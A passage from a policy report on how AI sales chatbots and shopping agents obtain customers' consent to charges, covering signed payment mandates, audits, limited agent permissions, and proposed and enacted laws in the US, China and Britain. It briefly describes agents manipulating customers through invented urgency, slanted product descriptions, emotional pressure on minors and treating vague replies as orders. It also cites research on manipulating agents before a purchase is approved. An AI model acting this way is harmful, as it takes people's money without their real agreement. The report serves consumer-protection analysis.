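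Someone also has to check the records, which Discover allegedly often failed to do. A company could have people who earn nothing from sales read a random sample of transcripts each week and decide whether the customer had agreed to buy. If they disagreed with the log in 3% of cases, the company would know it had a problem long before most of those customers complained. Since chats can contain private information, the company should delete the transcripts once the dispute period ends.

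### What a signature proves

The seller controls even a full transcript, but signed payment mandates make later changes to the record detectable. The best-known system is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), meant mainly for AI agents that shop on a buyer's behalf. In 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

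Suppose a man asks his shopping agent to find red running shoes. The agent chooses a pair, and the shop prepares a digitally signed checkout with the item and price. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent must then pass the details to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that no language model may run. The man checks the details there and approves them.

His approval produces two signed documents. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop that he authorised this purchase, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that he authorised the payment. Both contain a code calculated from the same checkout, so nobody can attach his approval to a different basket or a higher price without the change being detectable.

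A user can also authorise a purchase in advance, such as by telling the agent to buy the shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent must state its interpretation of the request, and the user signs a set of limits. Later, the agent signs the actual purchase with its own key, and the shop checks that the purchase falls within those limits. If the shop isn't sure what the user wants, it can ask them to come back and choose.

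In a dispute, the shop can use the mandates to prove which checkout the customer approved and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the customer read the screen carefully or that what the agent said beforehand was true. The first version of AP2 gives an example in which the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the customer approves the basket without noticing. The key evidence is then the customer's own signature on that basket. The example comes from a guide to how payment networks might assign responsibility, and each network sets its own rules. Still, a signature could leave a customer who misunderstood in a weaker position than an ambiguous "ok" would.

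Independent researchers have found the same gap. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed version 0.2 and listed 48 threats, rating eight as high risk in at least one set-up. No complete public system was available, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight. They conclude that if someone manipulates the information the agent relies on before the user approves a purchase, valid signatures do not ensure that the purchase reflects what the user wanted. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reaches a similar conclusion.

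According to that 2026 paper, mandates are strong evidence of the facts they contain, but not that the basket matched the person's request. They also work only with shops that have adopted them.

A clear screen could prevent some unintended approvals, but *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that neither AP2 nor a rival protocol from OpenAI and Stripe specifies what information a person needs to approve a purchase. It also matters who provides the screen. Under AP2, it can be a fixed part of the shopping agent's own app, a separate wallet or bank app, or part of a phone's operating system or browser. One company may play every role in the transaction. A bank's app would usually be the better choice, because a bank has less reason than a seller to make the purchase look attractive.

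According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for everyone involved in a payment to see what the customer authorised an agent to do. A bank could then notice that a shop was charging for a subscription when the customer had authorised one pair of shoes, but it still could not tell whether the customer had understood the authorisation.

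### Limits on the agent itself

The most reliable limit is to prevent the agent from charging the customer. *From Chat to Agent* (2026) proposes giving AI agents permissions that cover only one task. It mainly addresses personal data, but the idea suits sales as well. An agent that answers support questions could have no access to the ordering system or to stored cards until the customer asks to buy something. It then could not take a payment even if it misread an "ok" as agreement to buy.

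Developers also set rules for how their models may sell. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs them not to manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency, even if a deployer instructs them to. Such a rule could stop a storage chatbot from inventing a deadline, but it is less clear that it would stop subtler tactics, such as the flat descriptions of unsponsored titles in the book experiment.

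In *Agentic AI and consumers*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority puts more of the burden on deployers, advising them to train agents to reflect consumer law, to monitor errors and complaints, and to fix problems quickly. Deployers can also test an agent before release with the same instructions and sales targets it will have with real customers. They could simulate thousands of chats in which the customer gives vague replies such as "sounds good" but wants only technical help, so any order would be a mistake.

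Simulated customers may not misread an offer the way tired or distracted people do, so the deployer should also recruit human testers and ask them afterwards what they agreed to. The deployer should also keep checking after release. The model behind AI Watchdog agreed with the researchers' script 92% of the time when they selected it, but only about 80% of the time with real participants.

### The storage chat, rewritten

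No study has compared all these safeguards, so the table's ratings are judgements based on how each safeguard works and on limited evidence.

| Safeguard | Unnoticed | Misunderstood | Pressured | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed confirmation screen | Strong | Good, if the terms are clear | Weak | Strong |
| Read-back of the terms | Some | Some | Weak | Weak |
| Reply that states the price | Strong | Good for the price | Weak | Good, if separate software checks it |
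| Second channel | Strong | Some | Some, if the agent has gone | Strong |
| Warning during the chat | Untested | Some | Some | None |
| Delay and easy cancellation | Good, with a clear notice | Good, with a clear notice | Good | Good, with a clear notice |
| Full record | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards |
| Signed mandate | Good, with a separate screen | Weak | Weak | Strong |
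| No power to charge from a support chat | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |

A company would not need all of these designs for a plan that costs $9.99 a month. Suppose the storage company chose four: a support agent that cannot charge cards, a fixed confirmation screen, a reply that states the price, and a short delay before payment.

A woman tells a chatbot that her phone has stopped backing up her photos. The chatbot replies, "Your free space is full. You can delete some old files, which costs nothing, or buy more space. Which would you like to look at?" She types "ok". The chatbot can't treat that as an order, so it asks again whether she wants to free up space or see the paid plans. She chooses the plans.

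A separate screen now covers the chat and shows 200 GB of storage for $9.99 a month, the date of the first payment, and the last four digits of the card she saved two years earlier. To buy the plan, she has to type the monthly price, and a button of the same size lets her decline. If she types "9.99", her photos start backing up immediately, but the company waits two days to charge her. In the meantime, it emails her the terms, a copy of the chat, and a link that cancels the plan.

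This takes perhaps half a minute longer than "Shall I sort that out for you?" and is less convenient for someone who is busy. If she types "ok" and goes back to making dinner, her photos will still not be backing up when she returns, but she will not have bought anything.

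## Which changes in the law have been proposed?

The storage company could redesign its chat this way without a new law. American law already requires the company to disclose its terms and get consent before it charges a card, but doesn't require a separate screen, a typed price or a two-day delay. Legislators have proposed many rules for chatbots, but most are meant to protect children and people in distress, and few deal with a customer's agreement to pay.

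The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states. By late August, Gluck and Fryc (2026), who compile the tracker, had listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states. They sort the provisions into about twenty categories, such as age checks, responses to self-harm and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. No category covers consent to a charge, and the closest are limits on advertising in chats and on tactics that keep people talking.

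### Companion chatbots that ask for money

One enacted law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), mentions purchases. From 1 January 2027, it requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using certain manipulative techniques on minors. These include asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* confirms that the final law kept this item and lets private individuals sue.

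A companion chatbot therefore could not tell a 15-year-old that it will have to leave her unless she upgrades. It could still say the same thing to her father, because the list protects only minors. The law also exempts customer-service bots unless they sustain a relationship with the user and write things likely to stir emotions. Omar's broadband agent, which sold him a plan in one short chat, would be exempt.

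Like Washington, Oregon restricts manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, while California's earlier law has no comparable bans, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that all three states allow private lawsuits. A newer California bill on companion chatbots would include reasonably foreseeable financial harm among the harms it covers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

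Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists two broader bills. A Tennessee bill would make it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. It passed both chambers, but Gluck and Fryc's August list of enacted laws does not include it. A Virginia bill would limit emotional dependence among users of all ages, and the state's legislature has carried it over to 2027.

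The proposed federal Youth AI Privacy Act, sponsored by Senator Ed Markey, had passed a Senate committee by late August. It includes a congressional finding that chatbot advertising may be built into answers, or may steer users towards products because of how a developer trained the model. The agents in the book experiment did something close to this. A finding only explains why legislators want a law, and it imposes no duty on anyone.

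### The People-First Chatbot Bill

The most detailed definition of consent is in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill written for three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay. The bill requires a clear act in response to a specific request, which must appear in a standalone disclosure. The option to refuse must be at least as prominent as the option to agree and take no more steps. Accepting general terms does not count as consent, and neither does agreement that a company obtains through a misleading statement or a dark pattern.

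Omar's "yes please" would fail several parts of this test. However, the bill requires this kind of consent only for uses of personal data, such as training a model on someone's chats. To cover purchases, a legislature could apply the same definition to charges with little redrafting.

The bill would also ban companies from using a person's chats to choose or tailor advertisements. It defines an advertisement as something a brand pays the chatbot's provider, in money or otherwise, to display. If a publisher paid a bookseller to promote a book, the bookseller's chatbot could not use a reader's stated tastes to promote it. But a broadband company that promotes its own backup plan receives no such payment, so the ban would probably not apply to Omar's agent. A separate limit on using emotional profiles might apply if the agent had classified him as anxious and used that to sell to him.

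The bill would let users download their chat logs at any time, which would help Omar show which question he had answered. But this right covers only logs the company has kept. The bill lets companies keep logs for at most five years but sets no minimum, so a company could delete an embarrassing conversation the same day.

The groups released the model bill in January 2026, and legislators introduced it in seven states in the first half of the year. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) reports that Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version on 9 July. The U.S. Congress lists it as H.R. 9619. Gluck and Fryc's August list of enacted chatbot laws includes none from the seven states.

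### Rewards for reporting dark patterns

The legal scholars Cofone and Coomes (2026) want the law to rely less on individual consent. They argue in *Consent, design, and deceit* that privacy law has encouraged dark patterns by accepting formal but largely meaningless agreement. They propose legislation that prohibits dark patterns, rewards people who report them, and puts an authority in charge of investigating the reports. The *University of Toronto Law Journal* accepted the article in January 2026.

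Paying people to report deceptive agents could encourage victims to come forward, as well as help with detection. Access Now's *No more deceptive designs* points out that people who realise a design has trapped them may stick with their "choice" out of shame, embarrassment or frustration. People who never noticed a purchase cannot report it, but someone else could test the same agent and report what it does.

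Conversations would be harder to police this way than screens, because the person reporting an agent may have got it to behave badly by asking leading questions. The authority would need the company's records to learn whether the reported exchange was typical.

### Rules in China and guidance in Britain

China already bans some emotional manipulation by AI. Its interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). Providers may not manipulate users' emotions, or use other methods, to push them into unreasonable decisions that damage their interests. Unlike Washington's list, the ban protects adults too. Lawyers at the firm Han Kun read it as covering improper steering of spending and investment (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*).

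China's measures apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that they expressly exclude customer service. The fines are also small. A provider that refuses to correct a serious breach faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000, which it could earn back from about 105 customers paying $144 a year. The authorities can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which would hurt it far more.

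A Chinese policy document from May 2026 covers AI agents in general. Under it, users keep the final say over an agent's actions, and agents must not exceed what users have authorised, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The document also encourages voluntary credit ratings that would penalise companies for "induced consumption". In August, China's payment association issued industry guidelines that include a "know your agent" mechanism to prevent unauthorised transactions, according to Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026).

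Britain has explained how its existing law applies to agents instead of writing a new one. The CMA tells businesses to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review what their agents tell customers, and to disclose that an agent is an AI if this might affect people's decisions. Many sales calls would meet that condition, since disclosure cut purchases by about 80% in the loan-renewal experiment.

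| Measure | Status | Kind of unmeant consent it mainly addresses | Would it help Omar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's companion law | Enacted, in force from January 2027 | Pressured, for minors | No |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | Introduced in Congress and seven states | Pressured and misunderstood, through limits on advertising | It could give him the chat log |
| Reward scheme | Academic proposal | Unnoticed and misunderstood | Only if someone reported the agent |
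| China's measures on human-like AI | In force | Pressured | No |
| CMA guidance | Published | Any kind, if existing law covers the practice | It might prevent the sale, but it gives him no new right |

### Three stricter options

Legislators could also change what counts as valid consent. The three options below are this report's analysis. They draw on existing rules for other sales and do not describe particular bills.

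**Applying the phone rules to every agent.** A legislature could extend the consent duties for American phone sales to text chats and voice agents in apps. Before taking an order, the seller would have to state the price and conditions, say which stored card it would charge, get clear agreement to that charge, and keep a record of the exchange. Sellers could then no longer rely on an agreement that exists only in a log. The change would address most cases where customers agree without noticing and many where they misunderstand, but it would do little for customers who agree under pressure.

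The FTC's reopened subscription rule could impose some of these duties, but it would not cover a one-time $200 purchase. Drafters would also have to leave out the phone rules' exemptions, especially those for banks and for customers who call without being prompted. The duties should also cover human staff who sell by chat, since a vague question misleads a customer whether a person or an AI agent types it.

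**One proposal would make the deployer prove consent.** If a customer denied having agreed, the deployer would have to produce the whole conversation and show that a reasonable reader would think she knew what she was buying, or else refund her. The FCC's rules on switching phone carriers already work roughly like this. Unlike the People-First bill, the proposal would give companies a strong reason to keep their transcripts.

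The rule would protect customers who never gave consent or did not notice giving it, so Omar would win easily. It would protect customers who misunderstood only if the conversation showed some sign of the misunderstanding, so it would not help someone who silently took "$12 a month" to mean $12 in total. Dishonest customers might deny purchases they had meant to make, but a clear question followed by a clear answer would defeat their claims. Unlike Faraoni's much broader remedy, the rule would not require the deployer to prove that it had never manipulated the customer.

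**Requiring confirmation outside the chat.** An agreement reached in a persuasive chat would have no legal force until the customer confirmed it somewhere the agent could not take part. The seller would have to send her the terms and wait for her to accept them before charging her. France has a similar rule for when a seller phones a customer. The requirement would catch cases in which the customer did not notice she had agreed or her consent was invented, many in which she misunderstood what she was agreeing to, and some in which she was pressured.

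Deciding which chats are persuasive is difficult. If the test depended on the agent's tone or tactics, neither side would know whether a contract existed until a judge had read the conversation. It would be simpler to apply the rule only when the agent raised the product first and the charge would recur or exceed a set amount. Someone who asks a pharmacy's agent to reorder her usual contact lenses could then buy them at once.

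Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on how often customers agree without meaning to. Suppose 1,000 customers say yes to a plan and 100 of them do not mean it. If a tenth of the 900 willing buyers never get round to confirming, 90 people miss out on a plan they wanted, while the rule protects 100 from an unwanted charge. If only 10 of the 1,000 had not meant it, the rule would block 99 wanted sales to prevent 10 unwanted ones. These counts understate the benefit, because willing buyers can usually come back later, whereas the others would have had to notice the charge and argue for a refund. No published study gives the rate of unintended agreement, which legislators would need to know.

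### The case against new rules

New laws on persuasive AI agents may only add paperwork if existing law already covers the agents' conduct. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which finds that US state attorneys general are using general bans on unfair and deceptive practices against AI companies, instead of new AI statutes. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, Britain's CMA considers it likely to be unlawful under existing law for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests.

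This is a good argument against a new general ban on deception, but a weaker one against rules on consent, where the gaps in the law are specific. For example, nobody has to name the stored card before charging it in a text chat, and customers cannot sue under ROSCA. One of the clearest state priorities that PYMNTS describes is AI products that pose as licensed professionals, which is a different problem from an agent that misreads "ok". Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, writes that Florida's suit against OpenAI gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows lawmakers what they might prohibit. The CMA itself asks whether the current framework is fit for purpose as agents gain autonomy.

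Critics also worry that new rules would burden honest sellers and useful assistants. *Agentic AI and consumers* describes how agents could spare people tedious work such as switching providers, which is hardest for households with little time or confidence. A rule that adds steps to every transaction would reduce that benefit. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objects to vague definitions and asks for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. EPIC (2026), which supports regulation and helped write the People-First bill, raised a similar concern in a letter to Maryland senators, warning that another chatbot bill was ineffective as drafted and open to legal challenge.

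Some proposals do better than others on Reason's test. A company can tell whether its agent stated the price and named the card before charging it, but it cannot easily tell when praise becomes "excessive", a term in Washington's list. Rules on consent are therefore easier for an honest seller to follow than bans on manipulation, and a seller whose agent already states the price and names the card would have little to change.

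Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. The First Amendment protects truthful advertising, though less strongly than political speech, and does not protect misleading advertising. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Central Hudson* (1980), a restriction on truthful advertising must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. A state could therefore ban agents from inventing deadlines, but it would have more trouble banning a true and moving remark about baby pictures.

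Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. Duan and colleagues describe a Florida case in which a federal judge refused, at an early stage, to assume that it does. That case concerned the design of a companion chatbot, and another court could decide differently about a seller's advertising, since the seller has its own free-speech rights. The three stricter options avoid most of this dispute because they would restrict only when the company may take a customer's money, and the agent could still say anything lawful to persuade her. Mandatory price disclosures do regulate speech, but courts accept requirements to disclose facts more readily than bans on speech.

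Evidence supports the objection that people dislike repeated confirmations. According to the German Marshall Fund (2021), the consent prompts that followed Europe's data-protection law produced dark patterns of their own, which left out important information and misled people. Customers also stop reading prompts they see too often.

Unlike a cookie prompt, a prompt to confirm a charge appears only when someone is about to spend money, and it shows a price, which most people understand better than a description of data processing. Legislators could exempt small single purchases and prescribe the prompt's wording and layout, so that sellers could not redesign it to get more acceptances. Even so, they should test the prompt on real customers before making it compulsory.

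### Who has to act, and who has the evidence

A new duty helps only if someone can enforce it.

| Route | Who must act | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agency action | A regulator or attorney general | The company, but the agency can demand its records |
| Private lawsuit | The customer, usually with a lawyer | The company, and the customer may struggle to get it in arbitration |
| Refund through the bank | The customer, by disputing the charge | The company, which must respond if it wants to keep the money |

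Agencies can see patterns that individual customers cannot. The FTC, for example, obtained JustAnswer's internal tests and complaint figures. But an agency can bring only a few cases a year, and it often acts after a practice has gone on for years.

Private lawsuits do not depend on an agency's priorities, but Omar's $144 is too little to sue over. The People-First bill addresses this problem for violations of its privacy rules by letting users claim $5,000 for each one, or their actual losses if those are greater. If a legislature let users claim the same amount for charges they did not mean to agree to, lawyers would take such cases. A company that wrongly charged 10,000 people would face claims of at least $50 million. Claims of that size would deter a large deployer but could ruin a small shop over one badly worded prompt. Legislators could lower the amount for sellers that refund customers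 promptly. State legislators would also have to account for arbitration clauses, because federal law limits what states can do about them.

Disputing a charge through the bank takes the least effort from the customer, and for many of JustAnswer's subscribers it worked better than complaining to the company. But a bank employee with a few minutes for each case may accept a log entry such as "Terms accepted 14:08" as proof of agreement. The right to a refund would be much stronger if the seller had to send the bank the full exchange, including the question the customer was answering.

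Neither a lawsuit nor a bank dispute helps someone who never notices the charge. An agency would have to find such people by testing the AI agent or comparing a sample of the company's sales with the conversations that led to them.
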